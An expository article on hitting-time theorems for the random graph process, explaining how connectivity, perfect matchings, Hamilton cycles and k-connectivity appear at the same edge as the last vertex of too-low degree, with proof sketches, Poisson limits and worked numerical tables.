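# Hitting-time theorems: when a random graph gains a global property as its last local obstacle disappears

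## What a hitting-time theorem says

A hitting-time theorem identifies when a randomly growing network as a whole acquires some property. The network starts as n points with no links, and links are added one at a time in random order. For several important properties, mathematicians have proved that the network almost always acquires the property when the last point with no links gains its first or, depending on the property, when the last point with only one link gains its second.

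The subject took shape around 1960. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) added links one by one and asked what structure the network typically has at each stage. They were thinking partly of how railway, road and electricity networks grow. Most of the hitting-time theorems came in the 1980s.

### Graphs and the random graph process

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two different vertices. The vertices are labelled 1 to n, and at most one edge joins any pair, so there are N = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges. The complete graph has all of them. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges at it, and a vertex of degree 0 is isolated. The minimum degree of a graph is the smallest degree among its vertices, so "no isolated vertices" and "minimum degree at least 1" are the same condition. A graph is connected if a route along edges leads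 from any vertex to any other. A graph that is not connected splits into separate connected pieces, called components.

There are two standard ways to draw a graph at random. In the model G(n,m), every graph with exactly m edges is equally likely. In G(n,p), each possible edge is present independently with probability p. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Markbreit, 2026), lecture notes from Michael Krivelevich's course at Tel Aviv University, traces this model to Gilbert in 1959. G(n,p) fixes only the average number of edges, pN, where N is the number of possible edges, but all its outcomes with exactly m edges are equally likely, as in G(n,m). Independence makes G(n,p) easier to calculate with, and many results carry over from one model to the other when p = m/N.

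Both models produce a single graph, while the random graph process produces a sequence of graphs. It starts with n vertices and no edges, and at each step adds a missing edge chosen uniformly at random, until the graph is complete. This is equivalent to shuffling all N possible edges and adding them in that order. The graph after m steps has exactly the distribution of G(n,m), because every graph with m edges arises from the same number of shuffles, m!(N − m)!. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) describes how to obtain G(n,p) from the same process. Each possible edge gets an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and the graph includes only the edges whose number is at most p. For any fixed p, this graph is a sample of G(n,p), and as p increases from 0 to 1, the edges appear in uniformly random order.

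A property is monotone if adding edges never destroys it. Connectivity and the absence of isolated vertices are monotone, but planarity is not, because adding an edge to a graph that can be drawn on paper without crossings can make a crossing unavoidable. The hitting time of a monotone property is the number of edges present when the graph first has that property. It is random because it depends on the shuffle.

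An event happens with high probability if its probability tends to 1 as n grows. This describes a sequence of ever larger graphs, so it guarantees nothing about a graph of any particular size.

### The three classical theorems

Two further structures come into the statements. A perfect matching is a set of disjoint edges that together cover every vertex, so it can exist only when n is even. A Hamilton cycle is a closed route along edges that visits every vertex exactly once. In the random graph process, each of the following holds with high probability:

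1. The edge that reaches the last isolated vertex also makes the graph connected.
2. If n is even, that same edge also completes a perfect matching.
3. The edge that raises the minimum degree to 2 also completes a Hamilton cycle.

The first two theorems are usually credited to Bollobás and Thomason (1985), in *Random Graphs of Small Order*. But Perkins credits Erdős and Rényi with the connectivity theorem, citing their early count of components with two or more vertices, and Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, credits them with the matching theorem. For Hamilton cycles, Krivelevich (2015), in *Long paths and Hamiltonicity in random graphs*, credits Bollobás (1984) and Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi (1985). According to a technical report of December 1983, Komlós and Szemerédi had stated the result before either paper came out.

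*On Matchings and Hamiltonian Cycles in Random Graphs* (Bollobás and Frieze, 1983) places the matching and Hamilton theorems in a single series. For any fixed whole number k, with high probability, the edge that raises the minimum degree to k also gives the graph k/2 Hamilton cycles with no edge in common if k is even. If k is odd, it gives (k − 1)/2 such cycles and a matching that shares no edge with them and covers every vertex, or all but one when n is odd. Setting k = 1 gives the matching theorem, and k = 2 gives the Hamilton theorem. Bollobás and Thomason proved a similar series for connectivity. With high probability, the edge that raises the minimum degree to k also makes the graph k-connected, meaning that it stays connected after the removal of any k − 1 vertices.

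### One direction is free

Each of these theorems equates two hitting times. One of the two inequalities is immediate, because the global property can never come before the local one, whatever order the edges are added in. A graph with an isolated vertex is not connected (if n > 1) and has no perfect matching. A vertex with a single edge cannot lie on a closed route, which has to enter it by one edge and leave by another.

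The other half is that the global property comes no later, which is false for some shuffles. Suppose 100 vertices are split into two groups of 50, and all the edges inside the groups come first. The last isolated vertex can be gone after 50 edges, but the graph stays disconnected until all 2,450 internal edges have been added and edge 2,451 joins the groups. Bollobás and Thomason proved that the share of shuffles in which connectivity lags by even one edge tends to zero as n grows. Proving this means ruling out every obstacle other than an isolated vertex, and most of the work in this field goes into that step.

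A hitting-time theorem identifies the edge at which a random graph gains a global property. One can recognise this edge by looking at degrees, without examining the graph as a whole. The existence of such an edge follows from the definition of a monotone property. If the empty graph lacks the property and the complete graph has it, then whatever order the edges are added in, the property must appear at a single edge and can never be lost afterwards. This is as true of "the graph has at least 17 edges" as of connectivity.

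### Four vertices by hand

The smallest graph that can lose its last isolated vertex before becoming connected has four vertices and six possible edges. It needs at least three edges to be connected.

Call the first edge ab. Of the five edges left, only cd avoids both a and b, so the second edge is disjoint from the first with probability 1/5. If that happens, no vertex is isolated after two edges, but the graph is in two pieces. Any third edge joins them, so the graph becomes connected one edge after the last isolated vertex disappears.

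Otherwise, with probability 4/5, the first two edges share a vertex and cover three vertices, leaving the fourth isolated. Three of the four remaining edges touch the isolated vertex. If one of them comes next, the graph loses its last isolated vertex and becomes connected at edge 3. If the third edge instead closes a triangle, every missing edge touches the isolated vertex, so both events occur at edge 4.

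| How the process begins | Probability | Last isolated vertex goes | Graph is connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two edges disjoint | 1/5 | at edge 2 | at edge 3 |
| First two edges share a vertex, third reaches the fourth vertex | 3/5 | at edge 3 | at edge 3 |
| First three edges form a triangle | 1/5 | at edge 4 | at edge 4 |

The two hitting times therefore coincide with probability 4/5. The probability is also 4/5 that a perfect matching on four vertices appears as soon as no vertex is isolated. Starting with two disjoint edges delays connectivity but not a perfect matching, since those edges already form one. The matching is delayed when the first three edges all meet at one vertex, which has probability 1/5. No vertex is then isolated, but three vertices share their only neighbor, so a perfect matching first appears with edge 4. A Hamilton cycle always appears as soon as the minimum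 degree reaches 2, since every four-vertex graph with that minimum degree contains one.

The probability that the coincidence holds drops from 4/5 on four vertices to 31/42, or about 74 per cent, on five. Just before the connecting edge arrives there are exactly two components, and the coincidence fails precisely when neither is a single vertex. On five vertices this means a pair and a triple. There are ten ways to choose the pair, and for each the probability that both parts become connected before any edge joins them is 11/420, so the chance of failure is 110/420. The probability of coincidence still tends to 1 as the number of vertices grows, but it does not rise steadily. *Random Graphs of Small Order* (Bollobás, 2011) considers how far limit results can be trusted at modest sizes, using the 1985 paper's tables, which extend well beyond the sizes that allow exact calculation.

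### Thresholds, sharp thresholds and coincidences

Results about when a random graph gains a monotone property vary in precision. Three levels of precision matter here, and the coincidence of hitting times is the most precise.

The weakest claim is a threshold. A function p*(n) is a threshold for a property if the probability that G(n,p) has the property tends to 0 when p/p* tends to 0, and to 1 when p/p* tends to infinity. A threshold therefore fixes only the order of magnitude of p. Bollobás and Thomason proved that every monotone property has one, except those that hold always or never. The modern proof combines independent copies of G(n,p). Suppose each copy has the property with probability 1/2. The union of ten copies lacks the property only if every copy lacks it, which has probability at most 1/1,024, and the union is no denser on average than G(n,10p). Multiplying the edge probability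 by ten is therefore enough to raise the probability of the property from 1/2 to at least 1,023/1,024, whatever the property.

A sharp threshold is a stronger claim, because the probability must go from near 0 to near 1 between (1 − ε)p* and (1 + ε)p* for every fixed ε > 0, however small. Perkins contrasts connectivity, which has a sharp threshold, with containing a triangle (three vertices all joined to one another), which does not. When p = c/n, the probability of at least one triangle tends to 1 − e^(−c³/6). That is about 15 per cent at c = 1, 74 per cent at c = 2 and 99 per cent at c = 3, so the change is spread over a threefold increase in p, however large n is. Connectivity has its threshold at p = (ln n)/n, and its critical window, the range of p over which the probability climbs, has a width of order 1/n. The width divided by the threshold therefore tends to 0 as n grows. As a rule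 of thumb, thresholds are sharp unless the presence of some small substructure, such as a triangle, largely determines whether the property holds.

The coincidence of hitting times compares two properties within the same run of the process, and sharp thresholds are too coarse for this comparison. Minimum degree 1 and minimum degree 2 both have a sharp threshold at (ln n)/n, but they appear at different times. In a graph with a million vertices, the leading estimates are that the last isolated vertex disappears at around 6.9 million edges and that the graph reaches minimum degree 2 at around 8.2 million. As n grows, the difference between these edge counts increases but their ratio approaches 1, and a sharp threshold reflects only the ratio. Connectivity and Hamilton cycles therefore also share a sharp threshold, although a different local obstacle delays each.

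Connectivity and the absence of isolated vertices could have the same limiting probability at every point of the critical window without having the same hitting time. Erdős and Rényi essentially established that these limiting probabilities are equal. The window is of order n edges wide, so the limits would still be equal if connectivity always came 100 edges after the last isolated vertex disappeared. Ruling out such a lag requires following the process edge by edge. Conversely, if the two hitting times coincide with high probability, it follows immediately that everything known about the timing of the local property, including its threshold and critical window, also holds for the global property.

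A hitting-time theorem shows that two events coincide, but not when they happen. In *Graphon hitting times*, Gacitúa Fuentes, Kiwi and Pavez-Signé (2026) study both questions in a model where vertices have random types and some pairs of types are more likely than others to be joined. They prove that, under a mild condition on the types with few expected neighbours, the graph still becomes connected at the moment its last isolated vertex disappears. They need a separate criterion to determine whether this moment falls within a narrow range of edge counts. In the standard process, counting the vertices of low degree gives the timing.

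## Calculating when the last low-degree vertex disappears

A vertex in G(n,p) has n − 1 possible edges and is isolated if all of them are missing, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Expectations add even when events are dependent, so the expected number of isolated vertices is exactly n(1 − p)^(n−1).

For small p, the expected number of isolated vertices is close to n·e^(−pn), which falls to 1 when pn reaches ln n. This gives the threshold (ln n)/n. Near the threshold, we can write p = (ln n + c)/n, where c is a fixed real number. Then e^(−pn) equals e^(−c)/n, so the expected number tends to e^(−c) as n grows. A large graph has about 7.4 isolated vertices on average at c = −2, and about 0.05 at c = 3.

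### From the expected count to a probability

An average of one isolated vertex per graph could mean that every graph has exactly one, or that one graph in a thousand has a thousand and the rest have none. The distribution depends on how strongly isolated vertices tend to occur together, and this tendency is very weak. Only one possible edge joins any two vertices. If the first vertex is isolated, that edge is missing, which makes the second more likely to be isolated by a factor of 1/(1 − p). With a million vertices and p near the threshold, the relative increase is about 14 parts in a million.

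When many rare events are nearly independent, the number that occur approximately follows a Poisson distribution. A Poisson count with mean μ equals j with probability e^(−μ)μ^j/j!, so it equals 0 with probability e^(−μ). Here the count is the number of isolated vertices and μ = e^(−c), so the probability that no vertex is isolated tends to exp(−e^(−c)).

Filmus (2019) proves this by inclusion and exclusion in the lecture notes *Random Graphs (2017)*. The proof starts from 1 and subtracts, for each vertex, the probability that it is isolated. This subtracts graphs with two isolated vertices twice, so the proof adds back, for each pair, the probability that both are isolated, then subtracts the corresponding probability for each triple, and so on. For the vertices in a given set of size j to all be isolated, the j(n − j) edges leading out of the set and the j(j − 1)/2 edges inside it must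 all be missing. This has probability close to (e^(−c)/n)^j, and there are about n^j/j! such sets, so the j-th correction tends to e^(−cj)/j!. The limiting terms form the series 1 − e^(−c) + e^(−2c)/2 − e^(−3c)/6 + …, whose sum is exp(−e^(−c)).

The approximation holds for each fixed j, but the full sum has n corrections, so Filmus uses the Bonferroni inequalities. A partial sum that ends with a subtraction is never too high, and one that ends with an addition is never too low, so a large enough fixed number of terms gives the limiting probability to any desired accuracy. At c = 0 the successive partial sums tend to 1, 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.375, 0.367 and 0.368, approaching 1/e, or about 36.8 per cent.

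In general, the expected number of isolated vertices is only an upper bound on the probability that at least one remains, though it is easily mistaken for that probability. The two nearly agree when both are small. At c = 3, the expected number is 0.0498 and the probability is 0.0486. At c = 0, the expected number is 1 but the probability is only 0.63, and at c = −1, the expected number is 2.72, which is too large to be a probability.

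A large expected count does not guarantee that even one copy exists. Filmus gives the example of four vertices all joined to one another, with a fifth attached to one of them by a single edge. This shape has five vertices and seven edges, so at p = n^(−0.7) the expected number of copies grows like n^0.1. Yet with high probability the graph contains none, because the four-vertex core has six edges and the expected number of cores shrinks like n^(−0.2). When a core does appear, about 4n^0.3 edges connect it to other vertices, and each of them makes another copy. These rare graphs contain so many copies that the average grows. The terms for pairs, triples and larger sets establish that isolated vertices do not cluster in this way.

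### Edges, coupons and the meaning of c

The random graph process is indexed by the number of edges, so the result for G(n,p) has to be restated in those terms. G(n,p) has pN edges on average, which for p = (ln n + c)/n is almost exactly (n/2)(ln n + c). The actual number varies, but with a million vertices its standard deviation near the threshold is about 2,600 edges, which is equivalent to changing c by only 0.005. The probability that no isolated vertex remains after m = (n/2)(ln n + c) steps of the process therefore also tends to exp(−e^(−c)).

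The same formula applies to the much older coupon collector problem, which Berend and Sher (2025) trace back to de Moivre in *On a Conjecture of Schilling Regarding the Coupon Collector's Problem*. Each draw produces one of n kinds of coupon at random, and the collector wants all n. The inclusion-exclusion argument is almost unchanged, and it shows that after n(ln n + c) draws the collection is complete with probability tending to exp(−e^(−c)). This limit is the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the longest of many random waits. Here, that is the wait for the last missing coupon, or for the last missing skill if a learner picks up skills at random.

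An edge touches two vertices, so adding one is like drawing two coupons at once, and the graph needs half as many steps as the coupon collector. The match is not exact, because the two ends of an edge must differ and no edge can come up twice, but neither restriction matters here. Bloznelis (2026) notes in *On the strength of connectedness of unions of random graphs* that repeats are rare in this range. If the process allowed repeats, a graph with a million vertices would have only about 48 in its first 6.9 million draws.

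In *On random graphs I* (1959), Erdős and Rényi proved that the probability of connectivity has the same limit. Their proof uses a lemma that almost every graph in this range consists of one connected piece and some isolated vertices. They mention an earlier, unpublished result by Erdős and Whitney that amounts to a sharp threshold at (n/2) ln n edges. In a footnote, they compare their theorem with the number of boxes left empty when balls fall into n boxes at random, which is the coupon problem again.

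Papers define c differently. Erdős and Rényi wrote the edge count as (n/2) ln n + cn. Their c is half of the c in (n/2)(ln n + c), so in their notation the limit is exp(−e^(−2c)). Einarsson, Lengler and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity thresholds for bounded size rules*, write (n ln n + cn)/2, which agrees with the formula above. Bloznelis, who studies graphs made by overlaying many small random graphs, reverses the sign, so c measures a shortfall of edges. When each small graph is a single edge, c is the limit of ln n − 2m/n, and the probability tends to exp(−e^c).

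| Notation | Number of edges | Limiting probability of connectivity | c = 1, a million vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős and Rényi, 1959 | (n/2) ln n + cn | exp(−e^(−2c)) | 7.91 million edges, 87% |
| Einarsson and colleagues | (n/2)(ln n + c) | exp(−e^(−c)) | 7.41 million edges, 69% |
| Bloznelis | (n/2)(ln n − c) | exp(−e^c) | 6.41 million edges, 7% |

All three rows describe the same curve. The error comes from taking the edge count from one row and the probability from another. For example, combining 7.91 million edges with exp(−e^(−c)) gives 69 per cent instead of the correct 87.

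The safest check is to recompute the expected number of obstacles, which is the quantity inside the outer exponential. For example, suppose that a directed graph, whose edges each point one way, has n vertices and n(ln n + c) random edges, and that every vertex needs at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. A vertex lacks an incoming edge with probability about e^(−c)/n, and an outgoing one with the same probability. The expected number of obstacles is 2e^(−c), so the probability of having none should tend to exp(−2e^(−c)). *Hamilton cycles in random digraphs with minimum degree at least one* (Cooper and Frieze, 2023) gives the same limit.

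### Waiting for the second edge

A Hamilton cycle needs two edges at every vertex, so vertices of degree 1 matter too. Each vertex has n − 1 possible edges, so it has degree 1 with probability (n − 1)p(1 − p)^(n−2). The expected number of such vertices is close to n·(pn)·e^(−pn), which is pn times the expected number of isolated vertices. Near the connectivity threshold, pn is about ln n, so in a graph with a million vertices, when the expected number of isolated vertices has fallen to 1, the expected number with degree 1 is still about 14.

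Every further n/2 edges divides the expected number of degree-one vertices by roughly e. Reducing that number from ln n to 1 takes about ln ln n such rounds, since e^(ln ln n) = ln n. Giving every vertex a second edge therefore takes far less extra time than giving every vertex its first, because most vertices already have plenty of edges and only a few still need one.

When m = (n/2)(ln n + ln ln n + c), the expected number of vertices of degree 1 tends to e^(−c), while the expected number of isolated vertices is about e^(−c)/ln n and tends to 0. The probability that the minimum degree is at least 2 again tends to exp(−e^(−c)). Cooper and Frieze point out that Komlós and Szemerédi found the same limit for the probability of a Hamilton cycle.

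The Poisson law is slightly harder to prove here than for isolated vertices, because two vertices of degree 1 can be adjacent or share a neighbour. In *On the strength of connectedness of a random graph* (1961), Erdős and Rényi dealt with these cases separately, for vertices of any fixed degree, and showed that they contribute nothing to the limit.

Their result covers every minimum degree. For a fixed whole number k, the time to examine is

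m = (n/2)(ln n + (k − 1) ln ln n + c),

and the probability that every vertex has at least k edges tends to exp(−e^(−c)/(k − 1)!). The factorial appears because, when pn is large, a vertex has exactly k − 1 edges with probability close to (pn)^(k−1)e^(−pn)/(k − 1)!. It equals 1 for k = 1 and k = 2, so it is easy to forget until k = 3, where the limit is exp(−e^(−c)/2).

The same limit appears in the coupon collector's problem. In *On a classical problem of probability theory*, Erdős and Rényi (1961) found it for a collector who wants k copies of each of n coupons and has made n(ln n + (k − 1) ln ln n + c) draws. They remarked on the analogy with their random graph result. Berend and Sher describe a later theorem by Schilling and Henze in which each draw yields s different coupons and the number of draws is divided by s. With s = 2 this gives the graph formula in slightly different notation,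 since Berend and Sher subtract ln (k − 1)! inside the brackets, which removes the factorial from the limit.

### The critical window for a million vertices

For n = 1,000,000, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.63. The limit formulas then give the following edge counts.

| Probability that the last such vertex has gone | c | No isolated vertex | Minimum degree at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.10 | 6.36 million | 7.67 million |
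| 37% | 0 | 6.91 million | 8.22 million |
| 50% | 0.37 | 7.09 million | 8.40 million |
| 95% | 2.97 | 8.39 million | 9.71 million |

The leading estimates of 6.9 and 8.2 million edges come from the row with c = 0, so at each of these times the event has probably not happened yet. By 6.9 million edges, the last isolated vertex has disappeared in only 37 per cent of runs. On average, it disappears at about 7.2 million edges. This average is closely approximated by (n/2)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which follows from Berend and Sher's estimate for coupons drawn in pairs.

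The column for isolated vertices is very accurate at this size, with an error of about one part in 10,000 in the expected count at c = 0. The limit formula is noticeably less accurate for minimum degree 2. At 8.22 million edges, the expected number of vertices of degree 1 is 1.19 rather than the 1 given by the formula, and there are on average 0.07 isolated vertices, which the formula leaves out. With 1.26 obstacles expected in total, the probability of minimum degree 2 is about 28 per cent instead of 37 per cent, and it reaches one half at about 8.54 million edges instead of 8.40 million. The error shrinks only like (ln ln n)/ln n, so it would not be much smaller in a much larger graph.

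In a random graph with a million vertices, the probability of having no isolated vertex rises from 5 to 95 per cent over about 2.03 million edges. That is about 29 per cent of the 6.9 million edges at which the window is centred. For general n, the window is about 4.07 × n/2 edges wide and centred at (n/2) ln n, so its relative width is about 4.07/ln n. This tends to zero as n grows, so the threshold is sharp in the mathematical sense, but the transition is broad in a graph of any practical size. The relative width is 59 per cent for a thousand vertices and still 20 per cent for a billion, and it would fall to 1 per cent only when the number of vertices had 177 digits.

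For the same reason, the windows for the first and second edges overlap heavily. Their centres are (n/2) ln ln n edges apart. For a million vertices, that is 1.3 million edges, which is less than the width of either window. The gap exceeds the width only when the graph has more than about 10^25 vertices.

The probability that the last isolated vertex disappears at a step chosen in advance is at most about 2/(en), or 1 in 1.36 million for a graph with a million vertices. Erdős and Rényi calculated the equivalent probability for connectivity in 1959. Just before the edge that removes the last isolated vertex, the graph almost always has exactly one. By the Poisson law, the probability of having exactly one at any given step is at most 1/e, and the next edge reaches that vertex with probability about 2/n. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound.

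The exact edge is thus almost impossible to predict, but two events can still happen at the same edge in nearly every run. If someone ran the process many times on a million vertices and plotted the fraction of graphs that were connected against the number of edges, the plot would be a smooth curve. Each run becomes connected at a single edge, but that edge comes earlier in some runs than in others.

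## Proving that nothing else keeps the graph disconnected

A graph without isolated vertices can still be disconnected. For example, it might consist of two separate halves, or of one large piece and a detached triangle. To prove the connectivity theorem, one first shows that such splits are unlikely at any fixed time near the threshold. One then follows the process between two fixed times to show that the edge that removes the last isolated vertex also connects the graph.

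### Why counting cuts is not enough

A cut is a set of vertices with no edge to the rest of the graph. Every disconnected graph has a cut with at most n/2 vertices, so if the expected number of such cuts tended to zero, the graph would be connected with high probability. Filmus (2019) estimates this number in a later set of lecture notes, also called *Random Graphs*. For a set of k vertices to be a cut, all k(n − k) possible edges to the rest must be missing. When p = (ln n + c)/n, the expected number of cuts of size k tends to the positive number e^(−ck)/k! for every fixed k.

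At c = 0, this gives an expected number of cuts of size two of one half, however large the graph. Almost all of these cuts are pairs of isolated vertices, which the count of isolated vertices already covers. The cut is a new obstacle only if an edge joins its two vertices, which happens with probability p. With a million vertices, p is about 0.000014, so the expected number of isolated edges is about 0.000007. For larger cuts, too, the proof counts only sets that are connected internally, which are the components of the graph.

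### Counting components by their trees

Every component with k vertices contains a spanning tree, a set of k − 1 edges that links all k vertices without forming a cycle. By Cayley's formula, there are k^(k−2) possible trees on k labelled vertices. For a given set of k vertices to form a component, at least one of these trees must be present, and all k(n − k) edges to the rest must be missing. The expected number of components of size k is therefore at most

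(number of sets of k vertices) × k^(k−2) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(k(n−k)).

The product counts a component with several spanning trees more than once, but it is still an upper bound. For fixed k, it is close to (k^(k−2)/k!) · e^(−ck) · p^(k−1), so each additional vertex multiplies the bound by a factor of order (ln n)/n. With a million vertices and c = 0, the bound is 0.000007 for two vertices, about 10^(−10) for three and about 2 × 10^(−15) for four.

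This approximation fails for components that contain, for example, a tenth of all vertices. Filmus uses a cruder estimate for every size from 5 to n/2. A set of at most n/2 vertices has at least n/2 vertices outside it, so each of its vertices must be missing at least n/2 edges. At c = 0 this gives a bound of order (n/ln n) · (e ln n/√n)^k for components of k vertices. With a million vertices, e ln n/√n is about 0.038, so each extra vertex divides the bound by about 27, and the bounds for all sizes from 5 to n/2 add up to less than 0.006. The same estimate gives about 100 for components of two vertices, so Filmus calculates sizes 2, 3 and 4 separately.

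For very large components, Markbreit ignores the trees and uses only the missing edges. A million vertices can be split into two halves in fewer than 10^301,030 ways. At c = 0, a given split has no edge across it with probability about 10^(−1,500,000), which is still negligible when summed over all the splits.

So with high probability, the graph has no component with between 2 and n/2 vertices. At most one component can have more than n/2 vertices, so the graph consists of one large component and perhaps some isolated vertices. With a million vertices and c = 0, the probability of any other structure is at most about 7 in a million. The probabilities of being connected and of having no isolated vertex therefore differ by at most that amount.

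### From the same time to the same edge

This does not yet prove that the hitting times coincide. The bound of 7 in a million applies to one fixed number of edges, while the critical window for a million vertices is about two million edges wide. Adding up the bounds for every step in the window gives a total well above 1, which says nothing. The proof avoids this by examining the graph at only two times. Markbreit chooses

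m₁ = ((n − 1)/2)(ln n − ln ln n) and m₂ = ((n − 1)/2)(ln n + ln ln n),

which are about 5.59 million and 8.22 million edges for a million vertices. The proof then establishes that, with high probability:

1. After m₁ edges, there are some isolated vertices but no more than (ln n)², and all other vertices form one component.
2. After m₂ edges, there are no isolated vertices.
3. None of the edges added in between joins two of the vertices that were isolated at m₁.

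When these conditions hold, the two hitting times must coincide. Every vertex that is isolated at m₁ gets its first edge before m₂, and that edge must join it to the large component. So between m₁ and m₂ the graph consists of the large component and a shrinking set of isolated vertices, and it becomes connected when the last of them gets an edge.

The expected number of isolated vertices at m₁ is about ln n. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a count exceeds a given multiple of its average, so the probability that more than (ln n)² isolated vertices remain is at most 1/ln n. The tree count still rules out the other components, because moving from c = 0 back to m₁ only multiplies the bounds by powers of ln n. At m₂ the expected number of isolated vertices is about 1/ln n, which also tends to zero.

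For the third condition, suppose that (ln n)² vertices are isolated at m₁. About (ln n)⁴/2 of the roughly n²/2 missing edges would join two of these vertices, so each new edge does so with probability about (ln n)⁴/n². About n ln ln n edges arrive between the two times, so the probability that any of them joins two of these vertices is at most of order (ln n)⁴(ln ln n)/n, which tends to zero.

### How good the proof is at a million vertices

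With a million vertices, (ln n)² is about 191, and the last bound is nearly 10 per cent. But the average number of isolated vertices at m₁ is only about 14, so using the expected number of pairs instead of the worst case gives a much smaller figure.

| What the proof requires | Chance of failure, a million vertices |
|---|---|
| Some vertex is isolated at 5.59 million edges | about 1 in a million |
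| No component has 2 to n/2 vertices at 5.59 million edges | at most about 0.11% |
| No vertex is isolated at 8.22 million edges | about 7% |
| No edge in between joins two vertices isolated at 5.59 million | at most about 0.05% |

These figures imply that the hitting times coincide in at least about 93 per cent of runs. Almost all of the shortfall comes from runs in which an isolated vertex survives beyond m₂, and in most of those the hitting times still coincide, but later. Observing until 12.9 million edges instead would reduce the share of runs with a surviving isolated vertex from about 7 per cent to less than 1 in 100,000, and would raise the last figure only to 0.14 per cent.

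The coincidence fails far less often than even these improved bounds suggest. An edge between two isolated vertices usually does no harm, because the resulting pair tends to join the large component while other vertices are still isolated. Nearly every failure occurs because an isolated edge outlasts every isolated vertex. The probability of this can be estimated by multiplying, at each step, the expected number of isolated edges by the probability that no isolated vertex remains and by the probability that the next edge attaches such a pair to the rest, then summing over all steps. The total is approximately (ln n − 0.42)/n. For a million vertices this is about 13 in a million, or one run in 75,000. Even for five vertices, the formula gives 24 per cent, close to the exact answer of 26.

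### The lemma of 1959

In 1959, Erdős and Rényi proved a lemma they called "rather surprising": almost every graph in the critical window consists of one connected component plus isolated vertices. Their proof, which does not count trees, shows that with high probability at most ln ln n vertices lie outside the largest component. An edge between any two of these few vertices is very unlikely, so they are almost certainly all isolated.

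The number of vertices outside the large component follows the same Poisson law as the number of isolated vertices. *Markovian loop clusters on graphs* (2012) restates the result for a random graph with n vertices and (n/2)(ln n + c) edges. As n grows, the probability that the graph consists of one component with n − k vertices and k isolated vertices tends to exp(−e^(−c))e^(−ck)/k!. At c = 0, a large graph is connected with probability 37 per cent. It has one isolated vertex outside the large component with probability 37 per cent, two with probability 18 per cent, and three or more with probability 8 per cent.

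Erdős and Rényi came very close to the hitting-time theorem when they calculated the probability that the graph becomes connected at a particular edge. Just before that edge is added, the graph is disconnected, but a single edge can connect it. By the lemma, they could assume that it consisted of a connected component of n − 1 vertices and one isolated vertex, which the last edge could join to the component in n − 1 ways. The later theorem describes this same situation, but they used it to find when the graph becomes connected and did not state it as a result.

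However, their formulas do imply it. Suppose the graph after m edges has one isolated vertex outside a single component, and the next edge attaches that vertex. This can happen at most once in a run, so adding its probabilities for all m gives the probability that it happens at all. Near c, each is about (2/n) · e^(−c)exp(−e^(−c)), and successive edges are 2/n apart on the scale of c. The sum therefore approaches the area under the curve e^(−c)exp(−e^(−c)), which is 1, so in almost every run the connecting edge attaches a single isolated vertex. This supports Perkins and Filmus, who credit the theorem to Erdős and Rényi.

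### Surviving the loss of k − 1 vertices

A k-connected graph stays connected after the loss of any k − 1 vertices. As Poole (2014) explains in *On the strength of connectedness of a random hypergraph*, a graph cannot be k-connected if some vertex has fewer than k edges, because deleting that vertex's neighbours isolates it. Such vertices are the local obstacle to k-connectivity, as isolated vertices are to ordinary connectivity.

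The coincidence that Bollobás and Thomason proved for k-connectivity holds for every k from 1 to n − 1, even if k grows with n. The case k = n − 1 is trivial, since minimum degree n − 1 and (n − 1)-connectivity both require the complete graph. The theorem also covers k-edge-connectivity, which means that the graph stays connected after any k − 1 edges are removed. Every k-connected graph is k-edge-connected, and every k-edge-connected graph has minimum degree at least k. The hitting time for k-edge-connectivity therefore lies between the other two, and *Hitting time results for Maker-Breaker games* (2010) states the theorem as a coincidence of all three.

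For fixed k, the new difficulty is that the proof must cover every set of k − 1 vertices that could be deleted. Deleting a particular set from G(n,p) leaves an ordinary random graph on n − k + 1 vertices, but there are about n^(k−1)/(k − 1)! such sets. Poole, who extends the theorem to hypergraphs, shows that for any particular set, the probability that deleting it splits off more than about ln n vertices is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. Multiplying this probability by the number of sets therefore still gives a bound that tends to zero.

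Small pieces have to be counted separately. In their 1961 paper, Erdős and Rényi showed that when k − 1 deletions disconnect a graph in the relevant window, they almost always do so by isolating a single vertex. For k = 2, the graph must stay connected after the loss of any one vertex. The smallest obstacle that a minimum degree of 2 still allows is a pair of vertices whose only neighbours are each other and a third vertex, since deleting the third vertex cuts off the pair. In a graph with a million vertices and 8.22 million edges, the expected number of such pairs is about 10^(−11).

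It remains to show that the same edge gives the graph minimum degree k and makes it k-connected. The argument is much the same as for isolated vertices, and Diskin and Geisler (2024), in *Minimum degree k and k-connectedness usually arrive together*, give it for processes on certain sparser host graphs. Shortly before the minimum degree reaches k, one large part of the graph is already k-connected, and every vertex outside it has fewer than k edges. These vertices are so few and so scattered that the edges they still need almost always lead to the large part. Adding a vertex with k neighbours in a k-connected graph leaves the graph k-connected, so the whole graph becomes k-connected when the last of these vertices gets its k-th edge.

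### What changes at the last edge

Connectivity is a yes-or-no property, but the share of vertex pairs joined by a path is a natural measure of how close a graph is to being connected. Just before the connecting edge arrives, the graph almost always consists of a connected component of n − 1 vertices and one isolated vertex. Only the n − 1 pairs that include the isolated vertex lack a path, so the share is 1 − 2/n. With a million vertices, the connecting edge raises it from 99.9998 to 100 per cent.

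Most of this measure's growth happens much earlier. Erdős and Rényi found in their 1960 paper that once the average degree d exceeds 1, one component contains a positive fraction θ of all vertices, where θ = 1 − e^(−dθ). The share of pairs with a route between them is then close to θ². The table shows how both measures change for a million vertices.

| Edges added | Pairs with a route between them | Probability that the graph is connected |
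|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | under 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.75 million | 34% | 0 |
| 1 million | 63% | practically 0 |
| 2 million | 96% | practically 0 |
| 5 million | 99.99% | about 2 × 10^(−20) |
| 6.91 million | 99.9998% | 37% |
| 8.39 million | 99.99999% | 95% |

Once the graph has two million edges, two randomly chosen vertices almost certainly have a path between them, but the graph typically needs another five million edges to become connected. Those edges join the last few vertices to the rest, which hardly changes the share of connected pairs, but the graph stays disconnected until every one of those vertices is joined.

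The number of components is another graded measure that changes little at the end. It starts at n and falls by one whenever an edge joins two components, which happens n − 1 times in every run. The last of these edges connects the graph, reducing the number from 2 to 1.

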